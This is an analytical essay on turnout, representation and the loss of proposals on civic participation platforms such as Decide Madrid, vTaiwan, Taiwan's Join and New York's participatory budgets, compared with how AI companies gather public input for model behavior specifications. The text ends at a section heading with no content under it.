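# Turnout, capture and lost proposals on civic participation platforms, and what they warn of when the public sets AI values

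## The path from a public proposal to a decision

A participation platform is a website or process through which a public body or company collects proposals, votes or comments from the public. Governments have run such platforms online since the 2000s. Residents use them to suggest laws, sign petitions, divide up part of a city's budget or comment on draft rules. The authority or company that runs the process, called the host, then decides what to do with the results. Since 2023, AI companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. Whether this will go better for the companies than it did for cities is an open question, but cities have run these processes long enough to provide some evidence.

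Much of that evidence comes from Madrid. In 2011 thousands of Spaniards joined the 15-M protests, calling for "real democracy" during a financial crisis. According to the OECD's *Decide Madrid*, the city council launched the platform of that name in 2015, after corruption scandals had reduced trust in public institutions. One of its designers, Pablo Soto Bravo, was a programmer who had joined the protests and then became a councillor. The software is free to copy, and institutions in dozens of countries have since used it.

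### Four kinds of process

On an open proposal site, anyone can make a proposal and others can support it. A user of Decide Madrid fills in a title and a description, and the proposal then has twelve months to win the support of 1% of residents over 16. This is the site's support threshold, the number of supporters a proposal needs before the host must consider it. *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid* (Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that only two of the more than 28,000 proposals made since 2015 had reached the threshold.

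In a staged consultation, somebody picks the subject and the public responds in one or more rounds. Madrid's council posts draft ordinances and plans on the same website and invites comments. Its 2016 air quality plan drew more than 6,000. vTaiwan, the best-known example, is more elaborate and has an unusual host, a collective of volunteer programmers called g0v. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a short comparison by a German foundation, describes vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber. Facilitators first defined the topic and approached drivers, taxi firms and officials. Participants then voted on opinions in Polis (software that groups people by how they vote on each other's short statements). A public meeting refined the results, and a draft bill went to parliament. The volunteers ran all this but had no power to legislate, so the host's job on vTaiwan is split between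 two bodies.

Participatory budgeting lets residents propose and vote on projects that a public body will pay for from a set part of its budget. It is the oldest and most widespread of the four. *Participatory budgeting* (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces it to the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in the late 1980s and cites a count of roughly 11,700 cases in 71 countries in 2019. City councils are the usual hosts, though regions, schools and charities also run their own versions. A 2018 law made it compulsory for 66 Polish cities. In a typical cycle, residents submit ideas, experts check whether the ideas are feasible, residents vote, and the host builds the winning projects.

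Madrid's method of picking winners shows how much the result can depend on the counting rule. According to The GovLab's *Beyond Protest* (2017), officials rank projects by number of votes and work down the list, funding each one that fits within the remaining budget and skipping any that doesn't. A cheap project can therefore win funding over a more expensive one with more votes.

An e-petition is a request to a government or parliament that people sign online. On Join, a site run by Taiwan's government, anyone legally registered in the country can file one. If a petition gets 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply. A group of businesswomen used Join to challenge the rules that kept most menstrual cups off the Taiwanese market. They gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

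Platforms differ widely in what the host must do at the end of the process. On Join, the host must answer a successful petition. In Madrid, a winning participatory budget project goes into the city's draft budget. A citizen proposal that wins its vote there gets only a 30-day study by the council, because the Spanish constitution does not allow binding referendums at the city level. On vTaiwan, the government can decline to discuss an issue at all.

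### What it means to specify AI behavior

A behavior specification is a document stating how an AI model should behave. OpenAI shared the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. It introduced the October 2026 version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which calls the spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave". Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, most recently rewritten in January 2026, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish such documents and that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

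Some of the content is uncontroversial, since few people want a chatbot to help with a bomb. But much of it concerns questions on which reasonable people differ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan, and opening with a list of ethical questions would be a violation. Many people would choose differently, and a public process could in principle find out how many.

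OpenAI sets a few hard rules that nobody using the model can override, and a larger number of defaults, such as tone, that users and developers can change. Anthropic puts more weight on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly explains values and reasons, on the view that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also includes a short list of things the model should never do. The difference between the two approaches matters to people who want to influence the text, because they can more easily check whether a rule they asked for was added than whether their comment changed a paragraph about good judgment.

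A published document changes a model only if the company trains towards it, adjusting the model with examples and graded answers until its responses move in the intended direction. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude produces much of this material: conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then use these to train later versions. OpenAI also trains its models towards its document and tests them against it with a set of scenarios. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes model specs as one of the few tools for comparing what a model does with what its designers intended.

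Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. The general public has had some part too, and the September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credits several improvements to public input from a process called Collective Alignment. That process is an example of collective value-setting, which means using input from many people to decide what a behavior specification says or how a company trains a model.

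### Six stages

Civic platforms and AI companies use different words for what they do, but a proposal passes through much the same stages in both.

1. Invitation: the host announces the process and settles who may take part.
2. Entry: people sign up, prove who they are if the host asks them to, and submit proposals or comments.
3. Filtering: proposals drop out before anyone formally chooses among them, because they have too few supporters, repeat another proposal or fall outside the host's powers.
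4. Selection: participants vote on or rank what is left.
5. The host's decision: the host accepts, amends or refuses what participants selected.
6. Implementation: the host does what it agreed to do.

In practice, these stages overlap. In participatory budgeting, the host checks cost and legality before the vote, so it makes part of its decision during filtering, and voters see only projects that officials have already judged possible. Madrid checks citizen proposals after the vote, so tens of thousands of people can back an idea for months before the council tells them whether it is lawful. An early check spares voters that disappointment, but it also gives officials a veto when fewer people are watching.

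In the last stage, an AI company has to change the text and then change the model. Even if the company trains on the new sentence in good faith, the model can still follow it in most conversations and not in others. That failure is harder for the public to notice than a city's failure to build a bicycle lane it approved, since residents can see that the lane is missing.

### Counting what gets lost

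Attrition is the loss of proposals between submission and implementation. Each stage has a pass rate, the share of the proposals reaching it that survive it, and the overall result is the product:

share implemented = pass rate at filtering × pass rate at selection × pass rate at the host's decision × pass rate at implementation

The formula leaves out invitation and entry because it counts only submitted proposals, and those two stages lose people before they submit anything.

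In a hypothetical town, residents submit 1,000 proposals. Filtering leaves 100, voters select 40 of those, the council accepts 20, and 15 are carried out. The pass rates are 10%, 40%, 50% and 75%, which multiply to 1.5%. The mayor could truthfully say that the council accepted half of the proposals voters sent it, even though 98.5% of all the proposals submitted were never carried out.

Because the rates multiply, the final share can never exceed the smallest rate. If the town's council accepted everything voters selected and built all of it, the share would rise only to 4%, since filtering and voting had already removed 960 proposals. In a real case, Taiwan's Join platform, people had made 13,853 proposals by June 2022, and Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that 289 of them, about 2.1%, had met the threshold. Had the government granted all 289, roughly 98 in every 100 proposals would still not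 have been granted through Join.

Each rate in the formula covers only the proposals that reached that stage, so a host that loosens its filter will probably let through weaker proposals and see later rates fall. Merging also raises the number of proposals counted as lost. Madrid's officials contact people who submitted similar budget projects and offer to combine them. If five projects become one, four count as lost even though the merged project keeps their idea. A low share of proposals implemented is therefore a reason to examine each stage separately, but it does not by itself prove that the host ignored anybody.

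Turnout is the number of people who take part divided by the number entitled to. By the GovLab's figures, 67,132 people took part in Madrid's participatory budget in 2017, and 1% of residents over 16 was about 27,000. That means about 2.7 million people were entitled to take part, and turnout was about 2.5%. The GovLab praised the year's growth of almost 50%, which was real but started from a very low base.

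The other measure is the representation ratio, which is a group's share of participants divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the group takes part in proportion to its size, and anything below 1 means it is underrepresented. People aged 65 and over made up 23% of Madrid's population and 17% of the platform's registered users, according to Noveck and colleagues, so their ratio was 17 ÷ 23, or 0.74. They accounted for 12.2% of proposals, which gives a ratio of 0.53. The ratio depends on which activity one counts, and registering is the easiest. These figures are also approximate, because about a third of registered users left out their age or sex.

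Turnout does not determine how well participants represent the population. For a recruited panel, the organizer selects members to match the population on traits such as age and sex. The panel may have only a few hundred members in a country of millions, so its turnout is close to zero by design, but its representation ratios can all be close to 1. An open website can draw a hundred times as many people and still heavily overrepresent one kind of person.

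### Why compare AI companies with cities

The first reason is that cities have long records. Participatory budgeting is more than thirty years old and Decide Madrid more than ten, while the oldest version of the Model Spec dates from 2024. Outsiders have also studied the civic records, though they are not always fully independent. Madrid's council commissioned and paid for the evaluation by Noveck and colleagues, who still advised the city to redesign the platform or drop the citizen proposals feature, which its founders had considered the most important part. In AI, much of what is known about how public comments become model behavior comes from the companies themselves.

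The comparison between cities and AI companies has limits that could change the conclusions. A city has a list of its residents. In Madrid, people must verify an identity document to vote on a proposal, so the council can exclude non-residents, prevent double voting and calculate turnout. An AI company has no equivalent list. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. That is more people than took part in Madrid's 2017 budget, but nobody can calculate turnout because nobody has settled who was entitled to answer. It could be only users, or it could also include people who have never opened an account but whose job applications, news and schools are affected by the models.

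A city government also faces elections. According to Consul Democracy, the foundation that looks after the Decide Madrid software, the left-wing coalition that set up the platform lost power to conservatives, but the new government kept it running. A user who dislikes an AI company's behavior specification can switch to a competitor's model but has no vote on who writes the next version.

AI companies may not do worse than cities in every respect. A company can recruit a panel without a complete list of the world's people, and it has customers it could lose. Madrid had both a list of its residents and elections, and its citizen proposals still stalled.

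## Who takes part when anyone may join

Anyone can open an account on Decide Madrid, including people who live elsewhere. Because participants choose to join, they may differ from people who don't. To find out how, Noveck and colleagues examined the site's records from 2015 to 2021, which cover 668,244 registered users. The records have missing ages and sexes, and the city supplied no data on income, work or education, so nobody can tell from them whether richer residents take part more than poorer ones.

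### Registering and taking part in Madrid

Fewer than 6% of Madrid's registered users said they were under 30. If people under 30 made up even 15% of the eligible population, their representation ratio would be at most 0.4. People aged 30 or younger made up 6.2% of the users who submitted proposals, about the same as their share of accounts, so the shortfall seems to arise before they sign up. People over 65 are less likely to register, and those who do are also less likely to propose anything.

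The shortage of women arises almost entirely after registration. More women than men had accounts, but only 580 women took part in debates, compared with 1,300 men, so women made up 31% of the debaters who gave their sex. Assuming women are half of Madrid's residents, their share of these debaters was 0.62 times their share of the population, and men's was 1.38 times theirs. Another 750 debaters didn't give their sex, and the gap would disappear only if nearly all of them were women.

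Consultations were less lopsided, with 12,651 men and 9,332 women, a ratio of 0.85 for women. The evaluation's main text attributes this split to citizen proposals, but the counts in its footnote are for consultations. There was no shortage of women among sign-ups, so a council that looked only at those figures would have missed the gap in participation.

Counting sign-ups also overestimates how many people are involved. About 2,600 people took part in debates and about 22,000 in consultations, equal to 0.4% and 3.3% of the number of accounts.

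Men outnumber women by even more on some other online platforms. Noveck and colleagues report that men make up nearly 75% of users on Mudamos, a Brazilian site for citizens' bills, and made up 74% on Rahvakogu, which collected ideas for democratic reform in Estonia in 2013. Harassment of women online may be one cause, but it's hard to say how much it matters in Madrid, where most people use pseudonyms. Men don't outnumber women in all civic participation. Women were the majority at every stage of New York's first participatory budget, which relied on meetings and paper ballots.

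### Turnout in New York and Chicago

New York has two participatory budgets. Since 2011, some city council members have let residents of their districts decide how to spend part of the members' construction money. The city's Civic Engagement Commission runs a separate vote called The People's Money, which went citywide in 2023.

Turnout in participatory budgeting is low. *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (Doherty, Pavel and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that, on average over six years, less than 2% of eligible New Yorkers voted in the city council's process. It gives turnout of 1% to 3% for Spain and similar figures for Chicago. By comparison, about 15% of New York's adults voted in the 2021 mayoral election, a record low.

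More recent totals are larger, but they don't change the picture much. New York City Council (2025) counted over 93,000 voters in its 2025 vote. The People's Money drew 134,418 in 2026, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.2 Winning Ideas* (2026). The city has roughly 7 million adults, so that is about 1.9% of them, and real turnout must be lower because children can vote too. (The minimum age in 2023 was 11.)

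Turnout is higher in some neighborhoods. The 40th Ward's *2026 People's Budget Results!* (2026) announced a record 2,219 votes on how to spend $1 million in one part of Chicago. An average ward has a little over 50,000 residents, which would put turnout at about 4%. In Brooklyn in the late 2010s, local newspaper publisher Schneps Media reported 8,349 votes in the district with the most and 1,654 in one near the bottom. Both districts were in the same city and program, so the difference probably has a lot to do with how hard each council member's office and its allies worked to bring people in.

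### Who New York's voters were

The best evidence on who votes is more than ten years old. In the 2014–15 cycle, 51,362 people voted in 24 council districts, and organizers collected more than 22,000 questionnaires from them. The Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget* analyzed a random sample of 7,420 questionnaires. It compared the voters with the districts' whole population and, for race, with people who vote in local elections.

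People of color were 66% of residents, 57% of participatory budgeting voters and 47% of local election voters. Their share of voters divided by their share of residents was therefore 0.86 in participatory budgeting and 0.71 in local elections, where 1 would be proportional representation. Participatory budgeting voters closely matched residents on income, with 44% of voters and 45% of residents having household incomes under $50,000. Immigrants were more underrepresented than people of color, at 28% of voters and 38% of residents, a ratio of 0.74. About half of participatory budgeting voters belonged to no community group, and nearly a quarter faced a barrier to voting in regular elections, mostly because they were under 18 or weren't citizens.

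These are good results for a process with such low turnout, but there are reasons for caution. More than half of voters didn't fill in a questionnaire, and three districts returned none. The organization that led the research also sat on the committee that steered the process. Doherty and colleagues, however, cite three studies as evidence that people of color were no better represented in New York's process than in its elections. They also cite findings that Black and Hispanic residents were underrepresented among participatory budgeting voters in Chicago, and that these voters tended to be richer, better educated and homeowners.

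Participatory budgeting might also make people more likely to vote in regular elections. Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds (2023), in *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, linked New York participants to the state's voter file, which records who voted in past elections. They compared these participants with similar voters in districts without participatory budgeting, using coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad groups by their recorded traits and compares them only within each group. Taking part raised a person's probability of voting by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and by more among people who usually vote less, including young, Black and lower-income voters.

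Matching can only account for what is in the records. Someone who votes on a playground may already be growing more interested in politics, and the voter file wouldn't show that. Noncitizens, who made up about a tenth of participants in 2014–15, can't appear in the comparison at all. Still, the result counts against the idea that participatory budgeting merely gives habitual voters one more thing to vote on. Evidence from Prague also counts against it. Public Deliberation's *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation* reports that turnout in local elections there rose by 3 percentage points in districts that introduced participatory budgeting, compared with districts that didn't.

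### Who signs petitions in the UK

E-petitions reach far more people than participatory budgeting. The UK Parliament and government launched a joint site in 2015. The government must respond to a petition with 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers any petition with 100,000 for a debate. *Do Parliamentary Debates of e-Petitions Enhance Public Engagement with Parliament?* (Asher, Leston-Bandeira and Spaiser, 2019) reports that people using more than 14 million different email addresses had signed petitions by the end of the 2015–2017 parliament. The number of signers was smaller, because some people have more than one address. In a 2017 survey, 23% of respondents said they had used the system, about ten times the usual turnout in participatory budgeting.

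Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, but that evidently doesn't make the signers a fair mix of the public. In *Petition platforms must reach beyond the usual suspects*, Leston-Bandeira and Tacheva describe the typical petitioner as older, white, well-off and already politically engaged. They warn that petitions may amplify those who "already shout the loudest".

The finding on age doesn't carry over to other platforms. Decide Madrid underrepresents both the youngest and the oldest people, and in Cook County, which includes Chicago, younger people express more interest in participatory budgeting than older people. The pattern for wealth and education is more consistent. Wealthier and more educated people participate more in the UK and Chicago, though New York is an exception on income.

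### Why people stay away

Doherty and colleagues asked 1,446 residents of Cook County, which contains Chicago, how interested they were in each stage of participatory budgeting. For the final vote on local projects, 73% said they were somewhat or very interested. Actual turnout in Chicago is usually a few percent at most, so either something stops nearly all of the interested residents from voting, or they overstated their interest out of politeness.

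One obstacle is that many people don't know the process exists. Only 30% of the Cook County respondents had heard of participatory budgeting, and the researchers suspect the national figure is far lower. In Madrid, civil servants surveyed 75 people aged 13 to 31 as part of a training program, and 67% hadn't heard of Decide Madrid. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the low number of young people who sign up. Leston-Bandeira and Tacheva held focus groups with petitioners and non-petitioners, including people on low incomes and from ethnic minorities. Very few of those from rarely heard groups knew they could petition Parliament.

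Time matters more for the demanding stages. About half of the Cook County respondents had little or no interest in submitting ideas, joining a planning committee or attending a town hall. New York relies on volunteers called budget delegates, who spend months turning residents' ideas into proposals that city agencies will accept. In the 2014–15 cycle, only 44% of the people who signed up as delegates attended more than half of the meetings. Organizers provided food at nearly half of the public assemblies where residents suggested ideas, but childcare at only 13%.

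Interest, skills and confidence also differ between groups. In Cook County, people with a college degree scored 0.20 to 0.28 points higher on a four-point scale of interest than people who had only finished high school, and richer people were also more interested. In the UK focus groups, the barriers included illiteracy, poor English, a lack of computer equipment and not knowing what Parliament does. Before New York's first cycle, 40% of the men who became budget delegates felt very comfortable speaking in public, compared with 24% of the women.

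Finally, people consider whether taking part will change anything. Research that Doherty and colleagues cite found that people were more likely to attend when a meeting could make binding decisions, and more interested when it controlled a larger budget. Participants in the UK focus groups cared strongly about particular problems but distrusted politics too deeply to see it as a way to solve them, and good experiences with individual politicians didn't change their minds.

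Doherty and colleagues found that people who rated their local streets, parks and cleanliness more highly were more interested in taking part, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education. So were people who trusted their neighbors. The researchers had expected the most interest from people in run-down neighborhoods, who had the most to gain. Perhaps people in well-kept areas have seen local effort bring results. Whatever the reason, a host that opens a website and waits will tend to hear less from run-down neighborhoods.

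The same survey found that Black and Latino respondents were more interested than white respondents with similar incomes and education. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that these groups would turn out more overall, because the comparison adjusts for differences in income and education. The median family income was $30,000–$39,999 for Black respondents and $80,000–$99,999 for white respondents. If people with lower incomes are less likely to take part, a group can be more interested than others at any given income and still turn out less.

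### Online voting and outreach

The people who designed New York's first participatory budgeting cycle in 2011 disagreed about online participation. Some wanted as many participants as possible, while others doubted that people voting from home would weigh the proposals as carefully as people at a meeting. They settled on accepting ideas online but votes only on paper, according to *Whose Budget?* (2012) by Celina Su, a political scientist who sat on the steering committee.

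The council introduced digital ballots in 2015–16, and eleven districts let people vote from their own devices after registering in person. The next year, the number of voters rose by 45% to 102,800. The German Marshall Fund's *Update the Vote* attributes the rise to both online voting and more outreach, without separating their effects. It also reports that turnout hadn't risen equally across groups. Doherty and colleagues cite a study in Spain which found that moving participatory budgeting online attracted more young people but left out the elderly. Both cases suggest that online voting increases the number of participants without making them more representative, though neither isolates its effect from other changes.

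The People's Money, by contrast, has since shifted toward paper ballots. In its first citywide vote in 2023, New Yorkers cast 25,339 digital ballots and 85,032 paper ones (Schwach, 2023, *Queens leads the way in first-ever citywide "People's Money" vote*). By 2026 digital votes had fallen to 12,038 and paper votes had risen to 122,380, reducing the digital share from 23% to 9%.

The main reason is probably that organizers took the ballots to people. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.0 Voting* describes staff collecting votes at the Queens Pride Parade and other street events, while partner organizations canvassed neighborhoods. An ice cream company put ballot boxes in its stores and sold a People's Money flavor. It is unclear how well this reached underrepresented groups. Su (2026) writes in *Towards a "PB+"* that neither of New York's processes has an adequate evaluation in place.

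Voters in the 2014–15 survey reported how they had heard about the vote. These figures from the Urban Justice Center show large differences. A dash means the published findings give no figure.

| How voters heard about it | People of color | Household income under $50,000 | Born outside the US | Barrier to voting in regular elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 57% | 44% | 28% | 23% |
| School | 75% | – | 40% | 50% |
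| Someone at the door | 71% | 57% | 32% | – |
| Community group | 67% | 56% | – | – |
| Council member | 43% | 32% | 20% | 9% |
| Online or social media | 28% | 22% | 16% | 11% |

Some of this is unsurprising, because schools reach children, who can't vote in regular elections. The table can't show that door-knocking caused anyone to vote, because organizers may have knocked mostly in neighborhoods where people of color live. But the bottom row is a fair warning about whom a host will get if it advertises only on the internet. To publicize their assemblies and collect ideas, districts used online messages and flyers most often and door-knocking least often.

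New York's first participatory budgeting cycle suggests that more intensive outreach can raise the share of low-income and Latino voters. Community Voices Heard, a group with many low-income members, led the outreach. In District 8, centered on East Harlem, people with incomes of $10,000 or less were 4% of voters in the 2009 council election but 22% in the participatory budgeting vote. The Latino share rose from 39% to 48%. *Participatory Budgeting in New York City* (Su, 2014) later reported that districts that held assemblies for young people or non-English speakers had much higher voting rates among those groups.

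The outreach reached only the people it targeted. At one District 8 assembly, Su met some Chinese residents of public housing for the elderly. Mandarin and Cantonese interpreters were ready to help them, but the organizers hadn't had the money for targeted outreach to Chinese speakers, and interpreters were little help to anyone who hadn't heard about the meeting. Volunteers did all the written translation. Spanish speakers became budget delegates at about the same rate as English speakers, but speakers of Chinese and Haitian Creole did not.

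An experiment in Brazil provides stronger evidence that outreach raises turnout. Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon studied a state-level participatory budgeting vote and randomly assigned 43,384 people to receive either emails and text messages encouraging them to vote or no messages. The messages raised online voting by 4.7 percentage points, more than the entire turnout of many such votes. However, the state could only message people whose contact details it had, and organized groups can use the same technique to bring out their own supporters.

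### Whether low turnout matters

As with a recruited panel, a turnout of 2% would do no harm if the 2% wanted the same things as everyone else. A little algebra shows how much this depends on the "if". Suppose a city takes the level of support among participants as its estimate of support among all residents. Its error is:

error = (1 − turnout) × (support among participants − support among non-participants)

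Suppose 60% of participants want a new bike lane and 40% of non-participants do. At 50% turnout, the city overestimates public support by 10 percentage points. At 2% turnout, it overestimates by 19.6 points, almost the whole difference between the two groups. High turnout limits the error because participants make up most of the public, but at 2% the estimate is close only if the two groups hold similar views.

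People who take part may want much the same local spending as people who don't. Doherty and colleagues asked their respondents what they would do with $1 million to improve public spaces in their community, then coded the answers by type of project. Streets and traffic came up most often, in 38% of answers, followed by parks, lighting and sidewalks. People with a lot of interest in participatory budgeting gave much the same answers as people with little. The only clear difference was that the most interested mentioned streets and traffic less often. In the Brazilian experiment, people who received messages also favored the same sectors as those who received none.

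I would be a mistake to lean on this too heavily.

The coding would count two people as agreeing if both wanted sidewalks repaired, even if they disagreed completely about which sidewalk. The question suggested streets, lighting and parks as examples. It also measured the views of people who said they were interested, most of whom never vote.

Local repairs are also an easy case because few people oppose them, but petitions are often about divisive issues. One that Asher and colleagues studied called for a ban on driven grouse shooting, which has passionate defenders and opponents. An e-petition counts only supporters, so even a very large number of signatures doesn't show how many people disagree.

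Voters who match the public in age, race and income may still differ from it in their opinions. A ward's voters could have the right mix of all three and still be mostly parents from one school, who came because its playground was on the ballot. When 2,219 votes decide how to spend $1 million, a few hundred such parents are enough to change the result.

Who attends can also affect what participants come to want, and a survey of existing preferences cannot detect this. At an assembly in District 8, a man from the wealthy Upper West Side came to propose a stop sign near his home. After hearing that elderly people in East Harlem's public housing needed laundry rooms, he withdrew his proposal because he thought theirs should come first. Had he voted from home, the city would have counted him in favor of the stop sign. By 2014 the city had redrawn the district's boundaries, putting East Harlem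 together with poorer parts of the South Bronx, and Su noted that the same exchange could no longer take place.

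## How thresholds, duplicate proposals and long waits stop proposals

A proposal on Decide Madrid needs tens of thousands of supporters, in a city where most people don't use the site. Low turnout would do less harm if a proposal needed only a few.

### The route in Madrid

Any registered user can post a proposal, but only residents over 16 with a verified account can support one, so posting is easier than supporting.

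City staff remove proposals that are racist, insulting, criminal or spam. The others have twelve months to reach the 1% threshold, which meant 28,564 supporters in 2022. According to Noveck and colleagues, a proposal that succeeds goes to 45 days of public debate on the site and then to a seven-day vote, where it needs a simple majority. The council then spends 30 days studying whether the idea is lawful, practical, affordable and within the city's powers. If the study is favorable, the council publishes a plan of action. If not, it publishes its reasons or suggests an alternative.

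The city's own rules, in the Ayuntamiento de Madrid's undated *Directrices para el ejercicio del derecho de propuesta*, allow a longer debate of 90 to 150 days. A proposal that used its full year would take nearly 15 months to get through on the shorter timetable and up to 18 on the longer one. The same rules let the head of a department order a study of a proposal that has missed the threshold, so officials can rescue an idea they like.

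The threshold was originally 53,760 supporters, or 2% of residents over 16, according to *Madrid Decide*, by rxnetwalker. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, reports that the council halved it to 1% when no proposal had reached 2%, so the site's only two successes apparently depended on that change. Spanish law requires far more support, 10%, before residents of a larger town can force a formal local initiative, according to *Decide Madrid: A Critical Analysis of an Award-Winning e-Participation Initiative* (2020), a case study from the University of Zaragoza.

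### Two proposals out of 28,000

The two proposals that reached the threshold both went online the day the site opened, according to Aragón, Bermejo and colleagues (2018) in *Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy*. One was a sustainability plan from a climate coalition. The other, for a single ticket covering all public transport, came from one resident, according to the Spanish news site ESMARTCITY (2017). Both went to a vote in February 2017, 17 months after the launch. That round also covered the redesign of public spaces, and 214,076 people took part, about 8% of those entitled to vote.

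Both proposals won the vote. According to Noveck and colleagues, the sustainability plan led the city to create a climate monitoring commission, but the city rejected the single ticket. The second outcome seems less bleak given that, as ESMARTCITY reported in June 2017, the council had adopted 105 environmental measures, which included pressing the regional transport authority to create the ticket. The city evidently couldn't create it alone, but it studies such questions fully only after the vote.

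A simple calculation shows how little room there was for a third success. Leaving aside supports carried over from the year before, the number of proposals that can pass in a year is at most:

total supports given that year ÷ supporters needed per proposal

In 2020, all the proposals on the Madrid site drew a total of 32,226 supports. *Online platforms of public participation* (2020) puts the threshold for a single proposal at 27,622, so one proposal would have needed six of every seven supports given that year to pass.

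In 2015, Madrid's site drew 1,111,469 supports in under four months. That was enough to carry 20 proposals past even the original 2% threshold, but none reached it because users spread their supports over too many proposals. By 2020, the site was drawing hardly any supports.

### Four suggested causes, and a fifth

Noveck and colleagues offer four possible reasons people lost interest: the high threshold, the lack of results, the lack of feedback from officials and the number of duplicates. They measured what happened to the proposals, but not why people left.

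The threshold is clearly hard to reach. By 2018, no proposal posted after launch day had collected even half the support it needed. It is conjecture that people saw the threshold and gave up. Finland also offers evidence against blaming the 1% threshold alone. According to The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022), Finland's parliament must consider any citizens' initiative with 50,000 signatures, about 0.9% of the population, and 56 of just over 1,000 initiatives had reached that number by early 2022. That is roughly 5% of initiatives, compared with 0.007% of proposals in Madrid.

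Finland has more people than Madrid but had produced only about 1,000 initiatives in a decade, while Madrid had produced 28,000 proposals in less time, so Finnish signatures were spread across far fewer initiatives. A Finnish initiative that reaches the threshold also gets a hearing in parliament by law, which gives campaigners a better reason to collect signatures.

Duplicate proposals split support. In 2021 two users posted separate proposals for stricter fines on people who don't clean up after their dogs, and each got just over 1,000 supports. Nobody knows how many of the 28,000 proposals were duplicates. Merging duplicates would often still have left them short of the threshold. Together, the two dog proposals had about 7% of the required support. Aragón and colleagues grouped proposals by shared phrases and found 30 about the garbage tax, with 8,219 supports in total. Even if all 30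 had made the same request and no one had supported more than one, that would have been only 30% of the 27,064 supports needed at the time.

The effect of the lack of feedback is harder to judge. According to Noveck and colleagues, the city isn't permitted to comment on proposals, so many repeat existing laws or ask for things it can't do, such as building an airport in the neighboring municipality of Torrejón de Ardoz. They don't count these proposals, but suggest that sorting through hopeless ones discourages people from supporting the good ones, which is plausible but untested. The council's rules require officials to publish a monthly report on whether the city has the power to carry out the five most supported proposals, but thousands of other authors get no answer.

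Aragón and colleagues suggest a fifth cause, the order in which the site lists proposals. At first it put those with the most supporters at the top. The earliest proposals filled the first page, where more people saw and supported them, and new ones became nearly invisible. The council then switched to a formula from the discussion site Reddit that favors recent items. This suits news, which people lose interest in quickly, but a proposal that needs 27,000 supporters has to stay visible for much longer.

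Poor visibility may also produce duplicates. A search for "basuras", Spanish for trash, returned 273 proposals over about a dozen pages. Someone with an idea about trash collection could easily miss an existing proposal and post a duplicate.

The launch dates of the two successful proposals fit this explanation, but the proposals may simply have benefited from the attention a site gets only when it is new. The city could have tested these explanations by showing different users different rankings and comparing how many supports new proposals received.

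### The decline, and whether failure caused it

Residents posted an average of 6,190 proposals a year from 2016 to 2018 and 1,190 a year from 2019 to 2021. The number of participants in this part of the site fell from over 5,200 in 2016 to under 600 in 2020. These participants are probably the people who posted proposals, since 600 people are unlikely to have given 32,226 supports. Supports fell furthest, by 97% between 2015 and 2020.

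Noveck and colleagues' explanation amounts to a loop in which failed proposals convince people that taking part is pointless, and they leave. Those who remain give fewer supports, so the next proposals are even more likely to fail. The rules don't slow this down, because the threshold is a share of residents, whether or not they use the site. It rose by 1,500 supporters between 2018 and 2022 as the city's population grew.

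Two parts of the loop are well established. Proposals did fail, and a fixed threshold is harder to reach when fewer people give supports. The claim that people left because proposals failed has weaker support. The Zaragoza researchers interviewed politicians, civil servants and a few users in December 2018. The users all said they mainly wanted to see their contributions carried out or at least considered, and they complained that they couldn't find out what had happened to those contributions. This supports the loop, as does research from other cities showing that people are more willing to attend meetings with binding power, but the Zaragoza study included only nine interviews in total.

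The record of the debates section is evidence against this. Debates had no promised result and no threshold to miss, but the number of new debates still dropped from 2,665 in 2015 to 447 in 2016. The first proposals didn't run out of time until September 2016, so disappointment over them can't explain most of that fall. The novelty had probably worn off. People will sometimes take part without results if it is easy and they enjoy it. New debates rose from 85 in 2019 to 362 in 2020, after the city added a section for neighborhood discussions, although debates still led to nothing official.

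Politics may also explain the sharp drop in proposals between 2016–2018 and 2019–2021. Democracy Technologies reports that a conservative government took over in 2019 and cut the platform's budget, so the drop could reflect weaker promotion as easily as disappointment.

By contrast, participation in consultations started by the city rose from fewer than 400 people in 2019 to more than 21,000 in 2021, though the city ran about as many each year. Noveck and colleagues suggest that residents turned to consultations because the city had asked the question and seemed likely to listen. They may be right, but the rise happened during the pandemic, and one consultation on life under COVID-19 drew more than 500 proposals. The Zaragoza researchers found that the city usually gave no feedback on consultations either. If a lack of feedback alone drove people away, participation in consultations should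 have fallen too.

The data are consistent with the loop but don't establish it. A better test would track individual users to see whether those whose proposals expired were more likely to leave than similar users who had supported one of the two winners. The city has, or had, the account records for this. I would still bet that the failure of proposals explains some of the decline, because I find it hard to see why anyone would keep signing after 28,000 proposals had produced one commission.

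### What UK petitions add

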